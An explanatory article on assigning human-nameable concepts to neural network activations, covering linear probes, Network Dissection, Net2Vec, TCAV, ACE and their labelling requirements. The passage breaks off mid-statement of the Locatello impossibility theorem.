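# Assigning known concepts to neural network representations, and the labels and prior knowledge this requires

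## What it means to name a concept inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "zebra", through a long series of arithmetic steps. People can read the input and output, but the numbers in between have no names attached, because engineers specify only how the network learns, and training determines what each number responds to. Concept learning is the branch of machine learning research that tries to connect those numbers with properties people can name, such as "striped", "wooden" or "curved beak". These connections can help people check a network's behaviour. In an example adapted from *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a safety engineer may want to know whether an object detector's behaviour fits the rule that eyes usually belong to something that can move. To check this, the engineer must first locate "eye"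 inside the detector.

### Activations and latent space

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, calculates a new list from it and passes that to the next layer. The numbers that a layer outputs for one input are its activations for that input. In an image network they often form a grid, with several numbers for each patch of the picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wrote the grid out as one long list.

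Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. A thousand numbers specify a point in a thousand-dimensional space, which nobody can picture but where the same geometry applies. A layer's activations lie in a space called its latent space, and each photograph becomes one point in it.

Suppose, then, that a layer outputs only two numbers, and that four photographs produce these activations:

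| Photograph | First number | Second number | Sum minus 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Striped shirt | 2 | 5 | +1 |
| White horse | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Plain shirt | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Neither number alone separates the striped photographs from the plain ones, because the zebra and the white horse have the same first number, and the zebra and the plain shirt have the same second number. Their sum does, because the line on which the two numbers add up to 6 has both striped photographs on one side and both plain ones on the other. An arrow at right angles to this line, one step across and one step up, points towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues call such an arrow a concept activation vector, or concept vector for short. In a real layer the line becomes a hyperplane, the flat boundary that divides a space of many dimensions in two, but the arrow works the same way.

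### Concepts, labels and the task in symbols

A concept, for this purpose, is a property that people can name and that an input, or part of it, has or lacks. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, conceded that a precise definition is not easy and instead listed desirable properties: examples of a concept should mean something on their own, look alike, and matter to the prediction. Schwalbe ties concepts to natural language and counts anything that someone could attach as an extra label to an image or a patch of it, including scenes ("rainy"), objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept more broadly as any distinct, reusable unit of information, including units for which humans have no description.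 That definition suits someone asking what a network might contain, but searching for a concept by name requires a definition limited to properties people can name.

Treating every concept as either present or absent is a simplification. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) treats present-or-absent concepts as the simplest case and also covers concepts that vary continuously. For example, time runs along a line, and colour needs three dimensions.

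A concept label, also called a concept annotation, is a record of whether a given concept is present in a given input. A concept list is the set of concepts that somebody fixes before running a method. With these, the general task fits in a few symbols, which follow Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, with small changes. Split the network at the chosen layer and write it as

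$$f(x) = g(h(x)),$$

where $h$ turns the input $x$ into activations and $g$ turns the activations into the answer. A concept $c_i$ assigns each input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). For $n$ inputs and a list of $k$ concepts, the label $a_{ij}$ records somebody's judgement of $c_i(x_j)$, so a complete set holds $n \times k$ labels. The task is to find, for each concept, a map $e_i$ from activations to a score such that

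$$e_i(h(x_j)) \approx a_{ij}.$$

Ideally, the score will also match $c_i(x)$ on unlabelled inputs. The labels stand in for the concept, so if annotators disagree about what counts as striped, or tick the wrong box, $e_i$ will fit their mistakes too.

The most common choice of map is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. It computes $w \cdot h(x) + b$, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and predicts that the concept is present when the result is positive. In the toy example, $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -6$. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that the predictions match the labels. The vector $w$ is the concept vector.

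A good fit shows that an outside observer can recover the concept from the activations, but not that $g$ uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore describe the evidence from such methods as typically correlational, and want to see that changing the internal pattern changes the network's behaviour. Poorly chosen examples can also mislead. Kim and colleagues point out that even randomly chosen images yield a vector, so the existence of a vector labelled "striped" is no evidence that it represents stripes.

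### The assumption that a concept is a direction

When researchers attach a concept to a vector, they assume that the concept corresponds to the same direction in latent space for every input. This assumption is usually called the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the phrase's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

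*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes at least three claims that the word "linear" covers. Linear separability requires only that a flat boundary separate inputs with the concept from those without it. The directional claim is that changing only the concept always moves the activations along one fixed direction, though perhaps by different amounts. Additive decomposability requires that the vectors for simple concepts sum to the vector for their combination, so that "red" plus "square" gives "red square".

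The four photographs above satisfy the first and fail the second. If we treat the zebra as the white horse with stripes added, the stripes move the horse's point by (0, 2). Adding stripes to the plain shirt moves its point by (1, 2). These two directions differ from each other and from the arrow (1, 1) that the dividing line supplied. A linear probe would still classify all four photographs correctly, but adding its arrow to the horse's activations would not make the network treat the horse exactly like a zebra.

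Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the assumption, in which directions are the best representation of all concepts, from a weak version that covers only some. Linear probes have succeeded on many models and concepts, and adding a single direction to a network's activations can shift its behaviour as intended. Both findings support the weak version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions approximate some human-interpretable features over a useful range.

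Some of the evidence against representing concepts as directions concerns concepts that aren't yes-or-no. In the language-model activations examined in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), days of the week lie along a curve, and moving the activations along it from one day's average position to another's changes the model's behavior. This suggests that not every concept is a direction, but it doesn't obviously rule out a direction for "striped". Crabbé's objection in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) applies more directly to concepts like "striped", because examples of an ordinary concept may fall into several separate clusters. If striped animals lay in one corner of the latent space and striped fabrics in the opposite corner, with plain things in between, no single line could separate striped from plain. Crabbé replaces the vector with a region that covers all the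 clusters, and reports more accurate descriptions of how concepts scatter and explanations closer to human annotations.

Representing a concept as a region gives up the convenience of vectors. Schwalbe notes that with vectors, one can compare two concepts by the angle between them, or measure how the network's answer changes along one of them. This convenience is part of the appeal of assuming that concepts correspond to vectors, but it isn't evidence that they do.

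### The forms a label can take

The form of a label limits what researchers can learn with a method. According to Schwalbe, yes-or-no labels are the most common. Such a label for a whole image records whether stripes are present, but not where they are. If most of the striped photographs in a collection also show grass, a probe may learn to detect grass instead, and nothing in the labels will correct this. A pixel mask marks exactly which pixels belong to the concept. Researchers can lay the mask over a layer's grid of activations to test whether the response occurs in the right place, but someone has to draw the mask first. A label can also be one of several values ("rectangle", "triangle" and "circle" for shape), a continuous quantity, or a box around an object.

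Kim and colleagues used a looser form, a set of examples with the concept and a set without it. An analyst gathers photographs of striped things, adds random photographs for contrast, and trains the linear classifier on the two sets. In some of their experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough. The analyst doesn't have to define "striped" in words, but the resulting concept depends on both sets, and the second is easy to neglect. If we use only the zebra and the white horse from the table, the natural dividing line between them is horizontal, and the arrow points straight up instead of diagonally. Kim and colleagues used this dependence to isolate what distinguishes stripes from similar textures, by contrasting striped images with dotted and meshed ones.

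A label can also be a text phrase. A vision-language model, trained on images together with text, can score how well a phrase fits an image. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes how to do this for datasets that lack concept labels. The model CLIP converts the image and each phrase into vectors, and the similarity between the image's vector and a phrase's vector is the score for that concept. Nobody inspects each image, so the accuracy of the scores depends on how well CLIP represents the phrase rather than on how well an annotator understands it.

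### Reading a network and training one

Labels can be used either to interpret a network that is already trained or to train one. In the first approach, which surveys call post-hoc, an investigator leaves $h$ and $g$ unchanged and fits only the map $e$. Kim and colleagues chose it partly because users who already have a model that performs well may find it costly to switch to another. In the second approach, the labels are used to train the network to produce concept scores on the way to its answer. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) calls such models explainable by design. The best-known kind is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the listed concepts and then predicts the answer from them.

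When a probe finds stripes in a network that was never given labels for them, the investigator has learned something about that network. A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the activations may hold no information about stripes, the labels may be bad, or the information may be there in a form that no flat boundary fits. Training the network on stripe labels deliberately teaches it to represent stripes. This can't show what the network would have represented without those labels, but it does give people named scores to inspect between the input and the answer.

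### Choosing concepts and labelling them

In their usual form, both approaches require prior knowledge of the subject to decide which concepts to look for, and annotation to supply examples of each, before any analysis starts. Ghorbani and colleagues distinguished these two requirements when they criticized earlier methods. They wrote that those methods work when the user knows a set of well-defined concepts and has the resources to provide examples, but that the space of possible concepts may be unlimited or unclear, and people may choose the wrong ones. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a similar objection about visual cues that are local, entangled with one another or specific to one dataset.

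A larger budget can fix a shortage of labels, but not an investigator's failure to think of the right concept. An investigator can pay for more and better labels for "striped". But if the network recognises zebras by the grass behind them and the investigator's list contains only properties of animals, the analysis will miss the grass, even if every score on the list is perfect.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes known concepts from unknown ones. A known concept is one that the investigator can specify before the analysis, so it is an input to the method. The paper's example is the question "Does this text mention dogs?" An unknown concept is one that the investigator cannot specify beforehand as the answer to the question, so it is an output of the method. Suppose a researcher asks which properties of news headlines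 predict the number of clicks, and the answer turns out to be surprise. Surprise is an unknown concept in this case because the researcher, who already understood what surprise was, did not know that it was the answer.

Whether a concept is "unknown" therefore depends on the person and the question they are asking. Surprise would have been a known concept for an editor who already suspected it and wanted to test for it. An unknown concept can still have a name. Barez and colleagues also allow for units that have no human description, which are a harder case. They recommend concept bottleneck models when people know the concepts of interest, and suggest that discovery methods may be more useful in safety work, where the worry is often a failure that nobody has thought of.

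### Supervised and unsupervised concept learning

Surveys usually divide the field by whether concept labels are used. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, treat supervised and unsupervised concept learning as two ends of a spectrum. In supervised concept learning, human-annotated concept labels guide training alongside the task labels. This gives people control over what the concepts mean, and so more reason to trust them, but it takes an enormous amount of human labour. In unsupervised concept learning, the model forms its concepts from the task alone, without concept labels. This avoids the labour but gives up the control, and people have to work out afterwards what the concepts are. Schwalbe makes the same division for networks that are already trained, calling the two kinds concept localization and concept mining, respectively.

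Unsupervised methods still require naming, but it happens after the patterns are learned. For example, the software library described in *Interpreto* (2025) collects activations, learns recurring patterns in them, assigns each pattern a human-meaningful label, and estimates how much it matters to the prediction. A common tool for learning the patterns is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned set.

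Researchers use "supervised" and "unsupervised" inconsistently for methods that fall between the two extremes. When a language model writes the labels in place of a person, Sinha and Zhang still call the method supervised, while Poeta and colleagues have a separate class, "generative", for methods that produce their own annotations. When the concepts are given as text phrases, Kůr and colleagues would count the method as supervised, since they hold that a description specifies a concept just as an annotation does. *Chat-CBM* calls the same arrangement unsupervised because no image carries a concept label. It is safer to check who chose the concepts and who, or what, judged the images than to rely on either term.

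A method that uses no concept labels can still rely on a good deal of prior knowledge. *S²COPE* (2026) points out that such a method may still need to know the categories the images fall into. Someone has then already decided which categories to distinguish, such as zebras and horses, and the search for concepts starts from that decision.

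## Reading trained networks with labelled images, from 2017

Before 2017, researchers had already found single units in image networks that seemed to respond to nameable concepts, such as table lamps or bicycle wheels. They looked at the images that produced a unit's highest values and wrote down what those images had in common. This is slow work, and large networks have thousands of units. In the methods in this section, people instead label the concepts in a collection of photographs once, and a program then compares those labels with the activations of any network that processes the same photographs.

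### Network Dissection: naming single units

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) named individual units of convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the time. A unit is a small pattern detector that a layer applies at every position in the image, so its output for one photograph is a grid of numbers, called an activation map. A high number in the top left corner of the grid means the unit's pattern is strongly present in that part of the image. If a unit's high numbers keep falling on dogs, "dog" is a reasonable name for it.

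To check this automatically, a program needs photographs in which someone has marked where the dogs are. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"), with more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts of six types:

| Type of concept | Number of concepts | Average images per concept | Form of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | Whole image |
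| Object | 584 | 491 | Pixel mask |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Pixel mask |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | Pixel mask |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Automatic, for every pixel |

The counts by type add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one type. The team merged synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and dropped any concept with fewer than 10 images. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

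The procedure needs no training. The program runs every Broden image through the network and stores each unit's activation maps. For each unit $k$ it then finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. Activation maps are coarser than photographs, so the program enlarges each map to the size of the photograph's mask and keeps the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$. Finally, the program compares the unit's mask with the human mask $L_c(x)$ for each concept $c$, using a score called intersection over union:

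$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the number of pixels that lie in both masks divided by the number that lie in at least one. Suppose a unit's masks cover 400 pixels in total, the masks for "dog" cover 500, and 150 pixels lie in both. Then 400 + 500 − 150 = 750 pixels lie in at least one mask, and the score is 150/750 = 0.20. The score falls if the unit also responds to things other than dogs or misses much of the dog.

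Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, and if several concepts passed, they kept the one with the highest score. A score of 0.20 passes easily, but the cut-off is lenient. With masks of the same sizes, an overlap of 35 pixels would be enough (35/865), although more than nine tenths of the unit's mask would then lie off the dog. A low cut-off makes some sense because the threshold limits each unit to 0.5% of positions, so a unit that responded only to a concept covering 5% of all pixels could score at most about 0.1. The team also reports that moving the cut-off changed how many units got names but not the ranking of the networks.

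The team tested the automatic names on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw 15 images for each unit, with the regions where it responded most strongly highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of descriptions that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Early layers respond to simple shapes and textures, for which Broden has few words. For example, people described one unit as responding to horizontal lines, but the best match in Broden was "crosswalk".

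Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary directions in latent space do. They applied a random rotation to the 256-dimensional space of the fifth layer's units. The rotation preserved all the information, but the number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%. Individual units therefore match nameable concepts much better than random directions do, though a carefully chosen direction might do better still.

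Because the score means the same thing for every network, researchers could also use it to compare networks. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) sorted AlexNet's interpretable units by type. In the version trained on scenes, 36 of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer responded to colours, and 114 of the 194 in the fifth layer responded to objects.

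All of these counts depend on which concepts Broden includes. If it has no label for cobwebs, a unit that responds to cobwebs will get either no name or the name of something that often occupies the same pixels. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will not score well. An unnamed unit may therefore still be understandable to people, and a low count of named units can be due to gaps in Broden's labels as much as to the network.

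### Net2Vec: combining units

The fifth layer of AlexNet has 256 units and Broden has 1,197 concepts, so the layer can't represent most of these concepts with a separate unit for each. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used this argument in *Net2Vec* to motivate a search for concepts in combinations of units.

They kept Broden and the thresholds, but learned a weight $w_k$ for each unit in the layer. For a given concept, the predicted mask at each position is

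$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big),$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the unit's activation at that position, the bracket equals 1 if the unit is above its threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose two units are above their thresholds at some position, with weights of 1.2 and −0.5 for "dog". Their sum is 0.7, which $\sigma$ turns into about 0.67, and since this is more than one half, the position counts as dog. Training adjusts the weights so that the predicted masks fit the human ones. Choosing a single unit, as Network Dissection does, amounts to setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0.

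The list of weights is a concept vector, with one number for each unit. Fong and Vedaldi learned such vectors for the 682 concepts with pixel masks, and a second set for deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. On held-out images, the weighted combination of units did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of the masked concepts in the fifth layer and for 91.6% in the first. For some colours it scored up to four times as high. Most concepts didn't require the whole layer, though. In the fifth layer, mask quality peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN* (2023) compared its method with the 16-unit version, full Net2Vec and Network Dissection.

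Units also responded to several concepts. One unit in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so naming it "sheep" would be misleading. Fong and Vedaldi also criticised the practice of illustrating a unit with the images that activate it most, because these leave out images where the unit fails to respond to its concept. For many photographs of dogs, the best single "dog" unit never rose above its threshold.

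This is consistent with the rotation experiment. Single units match concepts better than random directions do, and learned directions usually match them better still. From the third layer on, units that did well alone also tended to receive large weights for about 80% of the masked concepts. But learning a weight for every unit needs more labelled examples than picking out one unit. Fong and Vedaldi found 133 concepts for which a single fifth-layer unit classified whole images better than the combination did. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and the extra weights had overfitted to those few images.

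### TCAV: testing whether a concept matters

Network Dissection and Net2Vec show where a concept appears in the activations, but a network can represent dogs without using that representation for a particular answer. TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") measures how a concept vector affects the answer. For TCAV, Kim and colleagues used the sets of example images described earlier instead of pixel masks.

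To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, an analyst first trains a linear classifier on striped and random images at one layer, then scales the resulting concept vector $v$ to length 1.

The next step uses photographs of zebras. For each photograph $x$, the program calculates how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved a tiny distance along $v$. This rate of change is called the directional derivative:

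$$S(x) = \nabla g_{\text{zebra}}(h(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $h$ and $g$ are the same as in the first section, and $\nabla$ is the gradient, which lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. In the two-number layer from the first section, the arrow for stripes was (1, 1), or about (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.5, 0.2), the directional derivative is 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.2 × 0.71, or about 0.5, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. If the gradient for another photograph is (0.1, −0.4), the directional derivative is about −0.2, so the same step would lower the score.

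The TCAV score is the share of photographs in the class for which the derivative is positive. If the derivative is positive for 83 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.83. Because only the sign counts, the score measures how consistently the concept raises the network's output for the class, but not by how much.

Any two sets of images produce an arrow, so a high score could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time, and record each score. A meaningless arrow should point towards "zebra" about as often as away from it, so its average score should be near 0.5. They then use a two-sided t-test, a standard statistical test, to check whether the average differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras.

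With 500 runs, the test can detect very small differences from 0.5. If the scores average 0.52 and typically vary by 0.1 from run to run, the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5 and passes the test, even though stripes would hardly affect the answer. The runs also differ only in their random images, so repeating them would not reveal that a vector represents grass instead of stripes.

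### What TCAV found, and what it cost

The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which Kim and colleagues knew roughly the right answer. They wrote captions onto photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions in which the captions were wrong to different degrees. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. The TCAV scores closely followed these results. The team also showed 50 people saliency maps, a common kind of explanation that uses a heat map to show which pixels most affected a network's output. People correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

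In widely used networks, TCAV gave many expected results, such as red mattering for fire engines. It also linked "female" to aprons, although nobody had trained the network to classify gender. In a medical network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, TCAV gave a fairly high score for grade 1 to a type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade. This was consistent with the network often mistaking grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

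With the 30 images per concept mentioned earlier, TCAV showed that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, in line with earlier pictures of what the network had learned. Broden has an average of 854 images for each object part, and someone had to trace the part's outline in every one. For TCAV, someone only has to decide whether a whole photograph belongs in the concept's set, and the random images need no decision. TCAV therefore takes much less labelling work, but its labels don't record where in the photograph the concept appears.

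TCAV also makes it much easier to add a concept. An analyst who wants to test for cobwebs needs only a few dozen photographs of them, whereas a user of Network Dissection would have to extend Broden. But the analyst still has to think of cobwebs first. Kim and colleagues listed finding concepts automatically as future work, and Ghorbani and colleagues took this up in 2019. Linear classifiers like TCAV's later became a common way to detect concepts in the representations of language models.

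### Changing the probe dataset

A probe dataset is the set of labelled inputs that an investigator uses to find out what a trained network represents. If a method describes the network, its results should stay broadly the same when the investigator switches to another reasonable probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), which appeared at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2023.

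They took one network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and explained it twice, first with ADE20k (19,733 images) and then with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. Each time they applied Network Dissection, TCAV's concept vectors, and a simple baseline that predicts the network's answer from a weighted list of the concepts in the image.

All three gave very different results with ADE20k and Pascal. The baseline explained the class "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, and by plaything and road when it used Pascal. Of 123 units that Network Dissection named with both datasets, 60 received very different names (69 by the count in the paper's appendix). One unit was a "pool table" detector according to ADE20k and a "horse" detector according to Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units passed the 0.04 cut-off for both of their names,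 so most of the differences probably don't arise because units respond to several things.

For TCAV, the team trained vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset and measured the cosine similarity between each concept's two vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.078, an angle of about 86 degrees. Two random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions would also be nearly at right angles, so the two "rock" vectors, for example, point in almost unrelated directions. Yet the classifiers that produced these vectors recognised their concepts well within their own datasets.

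Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the difference between the photographs. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. In the toy example in the first section, the arrow for "striped" likewise pointed diagonally or straight up depending on which photographs the analyst compared. A classifier only has to separate the examples it receives, and in a large space many boundaries can do that.

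The network's predictions were hard to reproduce on these datasets even without restricting the inputs to named concepts. The team retrained only the network's last layer to copy its original predictions, using all the activations below it. The copy matched the original on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. An explanation restricted to named concepts uses less information, so it should not be expected to do better. The authors recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but they admit that very few large datasets have concept labels.

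### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network first detects the fixtures and then uses them to identify the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that this is plausible only if the fixtures are easier to recognise than the room. They trained linear classifiers for Broden's concepts on the activations of a standard image network. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a concept above images without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. Higher scores mean a concept is easier to learn.

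The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For a dataset of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The problem remained even for the concepts that matter most to an explanation. The team took 10 random scene classes and the five leading concepts that another method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, gave for each. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

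These numbers may exaggerate the problem. The scene classifier learned from a dataset of 1.6 million images, while some concept classifiers had barely more than 10 positive examples. Fong and Vedaldi had already found that so few examples lead to poor concept vectors. A low score for screen doors may therefore mean that Broden has too few examples of them, not that the network can't recognise them. But an investigator can't use the score to tell which is true, and has no better labels to use.

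### How many concepts people can use

Even an accurate explanation has to be short enough for someone to follow. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them photographs with explanations for four possible scene classes. Some participants ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, and the ticks determined a score for each class. Others saw 10 example images for each class and no concepts. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking every box correctly would give the network's answer.

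| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people found | Median seconds per image | Agreement with the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 | 60.0% |

People missed more concepts and took longer as the lists grew. When asked to trade off simplicity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The authors conclude that explanations should use no more than about 32 concepts, whereas Network Dissection draws on more than a thousand. The limit is based on people's preferences and the concepts they missed, because their agreement with the network hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. Agreement was also barely better than with example images, and individual results varied widely. Participants knew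 little about machine learning, and the authors note that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

### What remains of these results

When the probe dataset changed, 54 of the 123 units kept the same or a closely related name, by the stricter count in the appendix. One unit was a "car" detector with both datasets, scoring 0.218 with ADE20k and 0.156 with Pascal. The caption experiment still supports TCAV, since its photographs closely matched the ones the networks had learned from. But an investigator can't treat a result from one probe dataset as a fact about the network in general. For example, "this unit responds to horses" is a claim about the unit's behaviour on Pascal's photographs. Where a second dataset exists, repeating the analysis on it and keeping only the names that agree would be an easy check. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method in a single setting,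 so how often names stay the same in other networks is unknown.

More recent methods try to avoid the labelled probe dataset. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, attach a small extra network to an image classifier's activations and train it to reproduce the vector that the vision-language model CLIP assigns to the same image. The training images need no concept labels. The extra network can then score the classifier's activations against a phrase such as "blue feather", as CLIP scores images. To find the image region that matches the phrase, the method weights each activation map by how strongly it affects that score and adds the maps, much as Net2Vec combined units. It then disables the most relevant units one after another and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls.

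Kuroki and Yamasaki checked the regions against Broden's human masks. They counted a region as a hit if it was more than halfway from random to perfect agreement with the mask. On a standard network, their method scored a hit in 24.7% of cases, compared with 19.9% and 11.4% for two earlier methods that use CLIP to name single units. The evaluation took the best of four candidate regions, and the hit rate fell to 14.9% with only the top candidate. For colours, the method did worse than both earlier methods. Dropping the labels has made the method easier to apply, but its regions are usually wrong by this measure, and checking them still required Broden's masks.

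The user must also still choose a list of concepts. Kuroki and Yamasaki can train their extra network without a list, and a user can then ask about any phrase, but the method scores only the phrases that the user supplies. They warn that too large a set lets in noise from irrelevant concepts, so a user can't avoid the choice by supplying a whole dictionary.

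## The first attempts without labels, and a proof of their limit, 2018 to 2020

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues tried to find concepts without a concept list or labelled examples. Their method, ACE ("automated concept-based explanation"), takes a trained image classifier and some photographs of one class, and returns groups of image patches that produce similar activations.

### ACE: clustering pieces of photographs

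Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 50 photographs per class. A simple program cuts each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the large segments can capture whole objects and the smaller ones parts and textures. This yields 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 per class. The program enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and stores the activations at a late layer.

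A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorts the segments into 25 groups, placing each segment in the group whose average activations are closest to its own. The program keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each group. It drops groups whose segments come from only a few photographs, such as a group of grass patches from a single picture of a police van. It treats each remaining group as a concept and ranks the concepts by TCAV score.

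For the class "basketball", the most important group showed players' jerseys, not the ball. The team found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they examined, so the network had learned a real pattern in its data.

The team also tested whether the network relied on the highest-scoring groups. On 1,000 new photographs, the five most important concepts were enough to reach about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly.

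### What people saw in the clusters

Thirty people took part in two tests. In the first, they saw six image segments and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for human-labelled concepts from Broden. In the second, they chose between four segments from one group and four random segments from the same class, and they picked the real group 95.6% of the time. Random segments are a weak comparison, but the first test shows that ACE's groups looked about as uniform as human-labelled ones.

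The participants then described each group in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Those names would lead to different labels for a photograph that shows only a hand. ACE leaves the naming to a person, though naming a group takes far less work than labelling thousands of images.

ACE also relies on photographs that someone has already sorted into classes, and on a similarity measure from a network trained on ImageNet's labels. It assumes that a concept is a patch of pixels, which excludes more abstract properties. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) warns that using segments could bias the explanations. This seems plausible, since an enlarged patch on a grey background looks unlike the photographs the network was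 trained on.

The groups don't always match the divisions people would make. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate groups for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores, and could not tell whether the network represented these surfaces differently or the clustering had split one concept into three.

In *Automatic Concept Embedding Model (ACEM)*, Jain (2023) trained a new model using ACE's groups in place of human concept labels. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, the model reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the same kind of model trained with human labels and 92.8% for an ordinary network. On photographs of birds, it did worse than the ordinary network, and Jain suspects that many of the groups captured backgrounds such as forest and sea. One group that helped the model recognise an albatross appeared to be water.

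### The impossibility theorem

Better segmentation and clustering might fix some of these faults. But researchers in a neighbouring field had already asked whether any method could guarantee finding the right properties in unlabelled data. These researchers assume that a few factors of variation, such as an object's size and colour, generate each image. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers corresponds to one factor, so that changing only the size changes only one number. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled data alone. They presented the proof at the ICML machine learning conference in 2019.

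The theorem assumes at least two factors, $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_d)$, which are independent and have a probability density:

$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i), \qquad d > 1.$$

Some process then turns the factors into an observation $x$, and the theorem places no restriction on that process. Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ from the range of the factors to itself with two properties. First, $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$. Second, almost everywhere,

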